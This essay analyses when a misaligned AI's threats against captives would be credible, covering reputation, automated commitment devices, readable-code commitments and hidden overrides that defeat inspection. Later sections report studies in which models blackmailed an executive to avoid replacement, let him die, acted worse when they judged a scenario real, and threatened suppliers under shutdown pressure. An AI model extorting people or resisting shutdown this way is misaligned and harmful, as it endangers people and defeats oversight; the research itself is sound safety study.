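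An AI that has backed down from a threat has a reason to pose as a new system, and one with no record has a reason to claim killings it didn't carry out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, methods for giving agents verifiable identities and telling instances apart are still at an early stage. An AI that wanted its record to count could sign every threat with the same cryptographic key. The signature would show that the sender held the key, but the sender's goals could have changed since the last threat.

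Human targets may not draw these distinctions. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which American participants read about an AI or human assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software at work or did its job normally. In the first, with 720 people, the AI's misconduct worsened opinions of chatbot assistants in general about as much as the human's misconduct worsened opinions of human personal assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged all AIs and all humans. The AI's misconduct still worsened opinions of AIs in general, but the human's misconduct didn't worsen opinions of humans in general.

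The participants were rating moral character in a short story, whereas a government facing a real threat would have more time and better advice. But if officials also generalised from one AI to others, one AI's cruelty would make other AIs' threats more believable and their assurances less so. An AI that expected this might leave the harm to another AI and take advantage of the resulting fear.

A rival AI might make the opposite mistake and pay too little attention to the record. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in games where players can cooperate or exploit each other. Letting players see how others had behaved produced much less cooperation than having the same players meet repeatedly. The models cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the previous round than with players that had no history. These results give only a weak reason to doubt that an AI target would respond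 to a reputation for punishing, because the games were about cooperation and used models, such as GPT-5.2, that newer ones have since overtaken.

### Whether reputation matters between states

Political scientists disagree about whether a state's standing firm or backing down affects what others later expect of it. For an AI, the equivalent question is whether 0.25 is the right figure. If later targets ignore the AI's record, the figure is zero, and no number of them can make the harm worthwhile for the AI.

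Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances, so they don't conclude that it will retreat again. They are readier to attribute its firmness to character. In the opening example, backing down would then leave later targets' chance of complying at 40%, so the harm would make a difference of only 0.15 and the AI would need fourteen later targets. Daryl Press studied decisions in Europe in the 1930s and during the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used opponents' records of backing down to predict what those opponents would do. He thought that power and the interests at stake explained the leaders' judgements much better.

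Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) object in *Revisiting Reputation* that these researchers have looked for reputation at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the opponent's past to judge what it cares about, so they concentrate on new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister pointed to Suez and Rhodesia as evidence that Britain wouldn't fight over colonial questions. A historian who read only the records of the crisis that followed would have found no direct sign of this reasoning.

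Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other, and whether the potential target had recently yielded without using force. They controlled for differences in power, alliances, distance, type of government and how often a state had been in disputes.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
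|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out challenges by the state it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than fifteen times as likely |
| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% more likely |

Yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new challenges over territory. The effect of yielding was about the same whether or not the leader who yielded was still in power.

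These data are observational, and states that yield may have weaknesses that their rivals can see but the dataset doesn't record. But the effect remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of states with itself over time, which removes the influence of any weakness that stayed constant. In War on the Rocks, they add that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges than those that refuse. A sceptic who replied in the same outlet accepted that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another.

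The evidence favours a limited form of reputation. States seem to learn from each other's conduct, and most of all from disputes that resemble their own and that they took part in. If this carries over to AI, then an AI that cuts off one town's electricity after a refusal should raise a target's r for another blackout much more than for a massacre. The finding about leaders gives some reason to think an AI's successor would inherit its record, but a retrained AI may have less in common with its predecessor than a new president's country, which keeps its borders and many of its officials, has with the old one's.

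Mercer's argument depends on how people explain each other's behaviour, so it may not apply to a rival AI. Press assumes that leaders have a fair idea of an opponent's interests without consulting its record, but a target facing a misaligned AI might have little idea of what the AI wanted. What the AI did when its earlier demands were refused would then be some of the best evidence, and reputation would probably matter more than it does between states.

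### Kidnappers who need a reputation for releasing people

Captors who want payment also need a reputation for keeping their promises. In *Kidnap*, Shortland asks how families and companies can trade with criminals they don't trust when no court will enforce the bargain. She answers that both sides need to expect to benefit later from being honest. In local kidnappings, gossip and social pressure may be enough to keep them honest. But kidnapping a foreigner looks like a one-off deal, so the kidnapper could take the money and kill the hostage as a possible witness.

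Insurers turn these separate deals into a series. About twenty firms at Lloyd's of London dominate kidnap insurance worldwide, and they share information about how each case ended. Their consultants can then reward kidnappers who release people and penalise those who cheat or kill. One kidnapper said that nobody would negotiate with a man known for murdering his captives. In Shortland's figures, about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely.

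Reputation alone can't explain that figure. Insured victims have employers who can pay and experienced negotiators, and the figure excludes terrorist cases. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* suggests that how negotiations are organised matters too. It compares kidnap insurance, which dates from the 1930s, with ransomware insurance. Ransomware insurers hadn't agreed on how to negotiate or built comparable institutions, although the specialists RUSI consulted warned that the two crimes were too different for their insurers to copy each other's methods.

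An AI that wanted concessions from many targets would need a reputation both for harming captives after a refusal and for sparing them after a concession. Harm that nobody can interpret could build the first reputation while damaging the second. Suppose the AI kills some captives after a refusal, but outsiders aren't sure whether the target refused or conceded. The next target might raise r, its estimate of the chance of harm if it refuses, from 0.30 to 0.55, and also raise c, its estimate of the chance of harm if it concedes, from 0.05 to 0.20. The gap between them would grow from 0.25 to 0.35, compared with 0.50 if everyone had known about the refusal. An AI that cares about its reputation should therefore make its demands and the answers to them public, and one that kills captives without explanation is probably not trying to bargain.

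Governments and rival AIs could copy kidnap insurers by keeping a shared record of every threat, the reply and what happened to the captives. Like better monitoring, this would make an AI's promises more reliable, but it would also let more parties learn of any harm the AI did. Insurers can accept that drawback because they nearly always intend to pay something, but targets that meant to refuse might not accept it.

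## Judging automated commitments to carry out a threat

Reputation can give the AI a reason to harm its captives after a refusal, but it may still choose not to. It could instead arrange for a machine to carry out the threat automatically before making its demand. Suppose it connects the dam above the town to a device that will open the gates unless the computing capacity has arrived by Friday night, and then gives up its own means of stopping the device. After a refusal, the AI would much rather keep the gates shut, because killing everyone would leave it 35 worse off, but it would have no way to do so.

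In the three-step game, the target refused because it foresaw that the AI, which decided last, would back down. The device removes that last decision, because a simple program acts when its condition is met, whether or not acting still achieves anything. Pauly and McDermott argued that leaders keep a choice even after an accident, but they made an exception for a doomsday machine that already exists.

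The AI still chooses, but earlier, when it switches the device on. If the demand is worth 20 to the AI, it loses 35 if the gates open, and nobody else is watching, it gains from the device only if the chance of a refusal is below about 36%. An AI that expects a higher chance of refusal would do better to have no device, or to pretend to have one. A target that hears about a device should therefore ask why the AI would have expected the target to give in, and how much the AI had left to lose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a claim to have automated nuclear launch would be more believable from a country that was losing a war and ready to gamble. An AI that is about to lose its data centres, and its captives with them, is in a similar position.

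### Three tests for a device

A device has to pass three tests:

1. The AI can't undo it.
2. The target can verify that the AI can't undo it.
3. It goes off if the target refuses, and only then.

Let k be the target's estimate of the chance that the device is real, switched on and beyond the AI's control. Let f be the chance that a genuine device goes off even though the target complies. In the earlier cost test, the AI would never have chosen to kill everyone, whether the target refused or complied. If a genuine device always works after a refusal, r is therefore k and c is k × f, and giving in is the cheaper course when

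k × (1 − f) > D/W.

With D/W at 0.2, the target needs the following confidence in the device before it should comply.

| Chance that the device goes off despite compliance (f) | k must be above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 80% or more | No value of k is enough |

As with other threats, the target can have good reason to give in even if the device is probably a bluff.

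Even if a device has no off switch, the AI could still prevent the deaths by draining the reservoir, jamming the gates or moving the townspeople uphill. An AI that runs the whole town has more of these options than a human captor would, so the target should look for anything the AI could do after a refusal to keep the captives alive. A slow harm such as thirst is hard to automate because the AI would have days in which to relent.

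The device also needs a signal that tells it whether the target has complied. If the AI sends the signal, it can back down by sending it after a refusal. If the target sends it, the target can stop the device without handing anything over. An independent sensor avoids both problems, but it can make mistakes, and either side might fool it. Compliance is hardest to detect when it is a matter of judgement, as with a demand for a fifth of the target's capacity in working order. It is much easier to detect when the AI wants the target to refrain from something conspicuous, such as bombing a data centre. A device therefore suits deterrence better than compellence. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reaches the related conclusion that simple mechanisms suit destructive threats but might not be able to represent the terms of a complicated trade.

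The device also doesn't make the AI's assurance that it will spare the captives if the target complies more believable. Even if the device doesn't go off after the target complies, the AI could harm the captives in some other way or set the device again with a new demand.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

The Soviet Union developed the closest real example, a system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, so that it could retaliate even if an American nuclear strike had killed its leaders. The journalist Nicholas Thompson explained how it worked in an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009):

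1. During a crisis, somebody in the defence ministry turned the system on.
2. The system looked for evidence of a nuclear strike on Soviet territory.
3. If it found any, it tried to contact the ministry, and it shut itself off if the connection still worked.
4. If the connection was dead, it gave a junior official in a bunker the ability to launch.

According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, rockets carrying radio transmitters would then have flown over the missile fields and sent firing orders straight to the missiles, bypassing the local crews. Blair thought only a small team had to be present, to carry out certain mechanical procedures.

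Accounts differ on how much the Soviet launch system left to people. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with former Soviet officials. Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that the existing system would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. The following year Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it was never built. Most later accounts include a human link, so Surikov was probably right.

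That link weakened the commitment. An officer who had just lost his country's leaders might well have launched, but he might also have decided that killing millions of Americans would save nobody. If he would have refused one time in four, r could not have been above 0.75.

Dead Hand also failed the test of verification, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it went into service, knew nothing about it. Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who had visited its bunkers, called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012), because such a system deters only an adversary that knows about it. Thompson gave three explanations for the secrecy. Soviet officials were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system, and they had built it partly to restrain themselves. Soviet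 leaders might have had ten minutes to decide whether a radar signal was an attack or a flock of geese, and if retaliation was assured, they could wait until they knew.

A misaligned AI might want a device for that last reason too. If it feared a sudden attack on its data centres, a device that would retaliate afterwards would let it ignore doubtful alarms. But an AI that wants a concession has to tell the target that the device exists, and explaining how it works would help the target disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to keep the source code of any automated launch system secret for the same reason. The target is therefore likely to get an announcement without proof, which an AI with no device could also make. If the target thinks that 15% of AIs in this position would really bind themselves and that all the others would claim to have done so, the announcement leaves k at 15%,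 which is too low to justify giving in.

### Devices that go off by mistake

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and didn't pass the warning on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, use his case to show what could happen if a computer made the decision. Even when people can override an automated system, they may not do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it.

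When Korobushin's interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger Dead Hand by accident, he said the system was off and would be turned on only during a crisis. Keeping it off until then shortens the time in which a mistake can happen. But Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly increased in a crisis, and an AI holding captives is in a crisis from the start.

A device that guards against an attack has to stay on, so it has more time to go wrong than one that waits five days for a payment. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% a day, f is 0.5% after five days, 31% after a year and 97% after ten years. If a government expected the device to stay on for a decade, complying would do little to keep the captives safe in the long run, because a false alarm would probably kill them anyway. The government might do better to attempt a rescue early, even with a poor chance of success,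 though a failed attempt could deprive the captives of years they might otherwise have lived.

An overseer, human or machine, that can block a threat from being carried out may make the threat more effective by stopping false alarms, which raise c. Suppose a device acting alone always goes off if the target refuses and has a 30% chance of going off if the target complies. The gap between r and c is 0.70. An overseer that blocks one genuine order in five and nine false alarms in ten would lower r to 0.80 and c to 0.03, widening the gap to 0.77. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to remove the human. Under the decision rule, however, removing every safeguard can make a threat less effective. A target shouldn't dismiss a device merely because somebody could stop it, and should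 ask what would lead that person to stop it.

False alarms also hurt the AI, because it can lose its captives after getting what it wanted. With f at 30%, compliance is worth only 20 − 0.3 × 35 = 9.5 to it on average. The AI then benefits from switching the device on only if the chance of refusal is below 21%, compared with 36% for a device that makes no mistakes. So a target that can see a device is crude has more reason to suspect that the AI hasn't switched it on.

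Someone else might also set the device off. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a hostile state or group could hack an automated launch system to start a nuclear war between its enemies. Anyone who would benefit from a war between the AI and the target could similarly try to trigger a device on a dam. The target could then lose the town despite having complied in full.

### How British citizens and MPs responded to an automated threat

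Nobody has tested how targets respond to automated threats against captives. The nearest evidence comes from three experiments in which Schwartz and Horowitz compared a nuclear threat that a person would carry out with one that a computer would. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other Russia's AI systems launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

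| Respondents | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not significantly |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower with automation |

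The study of 800 citizens included the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped it from the later studies because a real system might have an override. Each MP read both versions in random order, whereas each citizen read only one.

Automation made the MPs readier to back down, which is puzzling because it didn't make the threat more believable to them. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a computer, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to the public. The second explanation doesn't apply to a rival AI, because it has no voters. The first shouldn't apply either if the AI follows the decision rule. Being less sure of a 39% estimate shouldn't change its answer, because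 the rule uses only the average chance.

All respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they read that the launch system was on. The experiments therefore did not test the hardest question for a target, which is whether the device exists. Even with that confirmation, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at only 39%. Anyone who fully believed in an irrevocable launch system should have said close to 100%, so the MPs probably expected the system to fail or somebody to stop it.

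The citizens in the first study also thought automation made Russia more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed out. Their estimate of that chance rose by more than 13 points, so r and c went up by about the same amount. Under the decision rule, the automated threat gave NATO no more reason to hold back than the ordinary one did, yet the respondents became more willing to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of an accident could itself encourage a target to give in. That would make sense only if Russia then switched the system off. The MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents.

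In the first study, automation didn't significantly increase how threatening citizens found Russia or their support for military spending, though they already saw Russia as a high threat. If the same held for an AI, automating a threat might provoke little extra hostility toward it. But the respondents were people reading about a familiar country with a long record of nuclear threats, and a rival AI might work through r and c more carefully than they did. The modest size of automation's effect on r is probably a better guide than its exact value. If W is 100, raising r by 12 points adds 12 to what giving in would save, which changes the decision only if it was already close.

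### Commitments in readable code

An AI might also commit itself through its own code, if the target can read that code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs instead of making moves, and each program can read the other's text before acting.

His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both normally end up with 1. But suppose both hand in a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so both players get 3. If one player hands in a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an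 equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their worst to it. In the three-step game, the worst an AI can do to the target is to commit itself to harming the captives after a refusal, and the target can then limit its loss to 20 by complying. The worst the target can do to the AI is to refuse, which leaves the AI with nothing. Both of these outcomes therefore qualify:

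- The AI's program harms the captives unless the target's program complies, and the target's program complies. The AI gains 20.
- The target's program refuses whatever the AI's program contains, and the AI's program does no harm. Nobody gains or loses anything.

Readable code can make r certain, because the target can see whether the program would do the harm, but it doesn't determine which program the AI will choose to write. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches the same conclusion less formally. The AI might foresee that the target will refuse and so make no threat, or the target might see that the AI has bound itself and so give in, and neither result is obviously right. The essay also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If an AI can predict a government perfectly, it will know when the government has bound itself to refuse, but the government can't verify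 any commitment inside an AI it doesn't understand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines the further danger that the players may fail to settle on the same equilibrium. A program that punishes refusal could then meet one that always refuses, and the captives would be harmed.

Tennenholtz's exact matching is brittle because two programs count as different if their text differs even trivially (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025). Later designs, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cooperating programs, rely on proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) contains computer-checked proofs of how such programs behave towards each other when they can search only for proofs up to a set length.

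Proving how an AI will act requires code that a program can analyse, and a large neural network may not qualify. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that run a copy of their opponent, which can work even if the opponent is hard to interpret. A target could likewise run a copy of the AI, refuse its demand and see whether it carries out the threat. The target would need to be sure that the copy was faithful and that the AI wouldn't behave differently if it recognised the test.

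Most of this research is about cooperation. When Duclaux and colleagues let programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma learn more about each other, the programs cooperated more. But the same openness might not reduce threats. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites earlier findings that being able to simulate others can leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. It also cites findings that language models in games with readable code deceive as well as cooperate. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* noted that reading code to establish trust had no practical applications yet.

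### Whether an AI can bind itself better than a person can

Human captors are bad at committing themselves to killing their hostages. They get tired, lose their nerve and listen to negotiators. No court would enforce a contract to kill hostages, and Leskelä remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write one.

An AI could have its threat carried out by a delegate that runs continuously, has no conscience, and has a different goal from its own, such as punishing refusals whatever the consequences. Economists call this strategic delegation. For example, a manager whose only task is to keep a company in the market may fight off a competitor when the owners would have preferred to save their profits. But delegation makes a threat credible only if the target knows the delegate's goal. A delegate as complex as the AI is just as hard to read, and unlike the device on the dam, it might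 reconsider or accept a better offer. The target should therefore be more inclined to believe the threat when the delegate is simpler.

Leskelä doubts that AIs have much of an advantage over human kidnappers in making their commitments believed, even though a target could in principle examine an AI's code and data and nobody can read a kidnapper's intentions from his brain. AIs produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains are, unlike the elegant, easily understood programs that early writers on AI safety often imagined. People also share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together, so they might even be better at convincing each other than separately trained AIs would be. Leskelä thinks this could change if AIs later redesigned themselves to be easier to read. If so, the target should trust a redesigned AI's commitment more than its predecessor's.

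An AI whose code can be inspected could still cheat by hiding an override somewhere in its surroundings before the inspection, or by replacing its code afterward. The override could be a copy of itself with orders to stop the killing, which a human captor couldn't create. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists cryptographic methods that could prove which model produced a particular output. These might show that the program the target inspected was the one running, but they wouldn't rule out another program that could overrule it.

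How much a clean inspection should raise k depends on the inspector's chance of finding what the AI has hidden. Take the target that put k at 15% after the announcement, and suppose that every bluffing AI has a device with a hidden override. If an inspector who would find an override 60% of the time finds nothing, k rises to about 31%, and the target should give in if the device makes no mistakes. If the AI is so capable that the inspector would find an override only 10% of the time, a clean inspection raises k to just 16%, and the target should refuse. A highly capable AI may therefore find it harder to prove that it can't call off the threat, just as it finds it harder to plead that it has lost control.

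Inspection also requires the target's cooperation. Both sides of a trade want to verify each other's promises, but the target of a threat may prefer not to hear the details. Leskelä concludes that AIs would probably find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Many AIs that jointly built a trusted system to verify their commitments would also have reason to bar its use for threats, because extortion destroys value on average. A simple physical device may need little explanation, so the target's reluctance to hear the details may matter less.

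Refusing to inspect a commitment device protects the target only if the AI hasn't yet bound itself. If the gates will open on Friday whatever the target believes, refusing to inspect them only worsens the target's estimate of k. A target should therefore examine a device that it has reason to think is already on. If the AI instead offers to prove what a device would do before switching it on, the target has good reason to refuse.

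## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows about their threats

A target that can't inspect an AI's code can look at how similar systems have behaved. Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, into simulated nuclear crises and fictional offices where they could threaten someone. None of these models held a captive, and researchers had written nearly all the roles they played. Their behaviour is better evidence of when an AI makes threats than of r, the chance that it would carry out a threat if the target refused its demand.

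### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given only descriptions of these options, but Payne scored each one on a scale that reached 1,000, so he could count how often a model's action matched its signal.

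| Model | Actions that matched the signal | Rivals' ratings that called its signals highly credible | Open-ended games won | Games with a deadline won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 51% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 52% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins leave out the games in which a model played a copy of itself.)

Claude's actions matched its signals less often at higher stakes, which its average doesn't show. Its mildest actions matched 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-scale actions and 60% of its most severe ones went further than it had announced. In one game it signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened an all-out nuclear strike. Its rivals had this record in memory and still didn't adjust to it. The target of such an AI shouldn't treat the announced harm as an upper limit. If the AI threatens a one-day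 blackout, W should allow for a longer one.

These percentages don't give the target r, because they sort Claude's behaviour by what it did, not by what it threatened. A severe threat followed by a mild action would count among the mild actions, so the fact that none of Claude's most severe actions fell short of its signal doesn't show that it never bluffs about nuclear weapons. If an AI threatens ten massacres and commits two of them, it has announced every massacre it committed, but r is only 0.2. The signals also weren't demands with a penalty attached. Neither side saw the other's signal for a turn until both had acted, so the rival had no chance to comply first.

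### Rivals that relied on a record of restraint

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and the other models learned that they could escalate safely. It behaved very differently when a deadline approached. In one game against Gemini, it signalled an action worth 350 on turn 18 but took one worth 80. On turn 19 it signalled a nuclear campaign, worth 725, and chose exactly that. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said.

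Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game that it was close to winning. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

As in the earlier example, one harmless refusal can rule out a vengeful AI, but only if the AI's situation stays the same. An AI that backed down in March, when it had plenty of time, might not back down in June, a week before a government cuts off its power. Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario, because each deadline came with a different scenario. Still, a target should give less weight to a record of backing down if the AI now has much more to lose by waiting.

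The simulation also included random accidents, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only that model was told about the accident. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents escalated its actions to that level twice, once from that campaign on turn 19. After an accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to take advantage of this. So an AI that floods part of a town by mistake may have a reason to pretend it did so deliberately. The target should check the state of the dam before raising r for the next threat.

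### Why nuclear threats rarely worked

Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. These moves seldom made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signalling as well as use, and after 18% of actions at or above tactical use. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

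If AI targets really refused this often, automating a threat against them would not be worth the risk. Switching on the device on the dam made sense only if the chance of refusal was below about 36%, and with these targets the chance would be 82%.

But the game's scoring discouraged concessions. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its rival conceded at least as much. The prompts also encouraged escalation. They told one model that its opportunity might not come again, and described one leader as prone to dramatic gestures. Payne suggests that training may have made concession hard for the models to choose, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation, but the scoring is a simpler explanation.

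Payne answers the worry about prompts by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles. That is a good reason to think the prompts didn't determine everything, but the prompts could still explain what all three models had in common, including their refusal to concede. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a misaligned AI, because there were only 21 games and newer models have since replaced all three.

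The closest example here to a threat against captives came in a game with a deadline, when Gemini threatened to launch its full nuclear arsenal at the rival's cities unless the rival stopped all its operations. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once in the tournament, but in a different scenario.

### The blackmail experiment of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Each model played Alex, an AI that monitored a fictional company's email. In the main version, Anthropic instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex then read emails showing that the company was changing direction and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked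 like the only way to stop him.

| Model | Blackmailed, with conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmailed, with replacement only | Let the executive die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

Even in the main version, some models blackmailed far less often, including GPT-4o (15%) and Llama 4 Maverick (0%). When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

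The threat in these cases was to expose a secret, not to injure a captive. The AI could carry it out with one email and would lose almost nothing except its leverage. In one message, Claude Opus 4 warned that the details would go out if Johnson went ahead with the shutdown, but it couldn't send them after being shut down. To make the threat credible, it would have had to schedule the email beforehand, as a simple commitment device. Anthropic counted attempts at blackmail, so the rates measure how readily models made the threat and don't measure r.

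In a few runs, the model carried out the harm without threatening it first. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to Johnson's wife, posing as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company.

The last column of the table comes from a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called extremely contrived. Johnson was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models in this test cancelled it at least half the time. But they demanded nothing from him, and his death would itself prevent the replacement, so this resembles a captor killing someone it wants dead more than one carrying out a threat. The result does suggest that these models had no firm rule against killing that would have kept r at zero.

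Anthropic repeatedly revised its prompts to make two of its own models misbehave, so the rates are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. The models might also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. In 500 runs of the replacement scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. If those statements reflected what it believed, a test could understate how badly an AI would act with real captives. But a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer, and Anthropic drew no firm conclusion.

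### Later models on the same test

By 2026, the original scenario no longer produced blackmail from Anthropic's models. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reported a perfect score for every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also found no blackmail in a small replication, although some answers reached the length limit while the model was still refusing. It concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

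In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate. They think the Claude 4 models blackmailed mainly because nearly all their safety training was chat, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar role, they suggest, the models fell back on what they had learned from internet text and fiction about how AIs behave.

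Training a model on examples of an AI refusing in similar situations only reduced misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well, even though the conversations were very different from the tests.

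A perfect score on a blackmail test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios.

Suppose a target thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI would carry out threats against captives, and then learns that the AI passed a blackmail test. A harmless AI would always pass. If the developer had trained the AI on similar cases, a dangerous one might pass 80% of the time, so the result would lower the target's estimate only from 50% to 44%. If the test was new to the AI and a dangerous one would pass only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to 9%.

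Even a good test of AI behaviour has limited use once an AI is holding a town hostage. Training has already failed to prevent that, so the good behaviour of other models gives little reassurance. Their test scores are better evidence of how rarely such an AI might arise than of what it would do if its demands were refused.

### Threats outside the blackmail test

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. This shows that an AI may supply the leverage for a person's threat, but not how common such help is, because the researchers deliberately searched for striking cases. The target of such a threat should consider what the person would lose by carrying it out,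 as well as what the AI would lose.

A threat to cut off supplies is closer to the case of the town. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes a simulated business in which Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to control prices. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the test, this was an earlier version of the model, and it had been told in its prompt that only the most profitable agents would keep operating and the rest would be shut down. The prompt gave the model a strong motive, but the model found its own way to create the dependence that made the threat possible. A town that lets an AI take over its water supply for convenience might give the AI the same kind of leverage.

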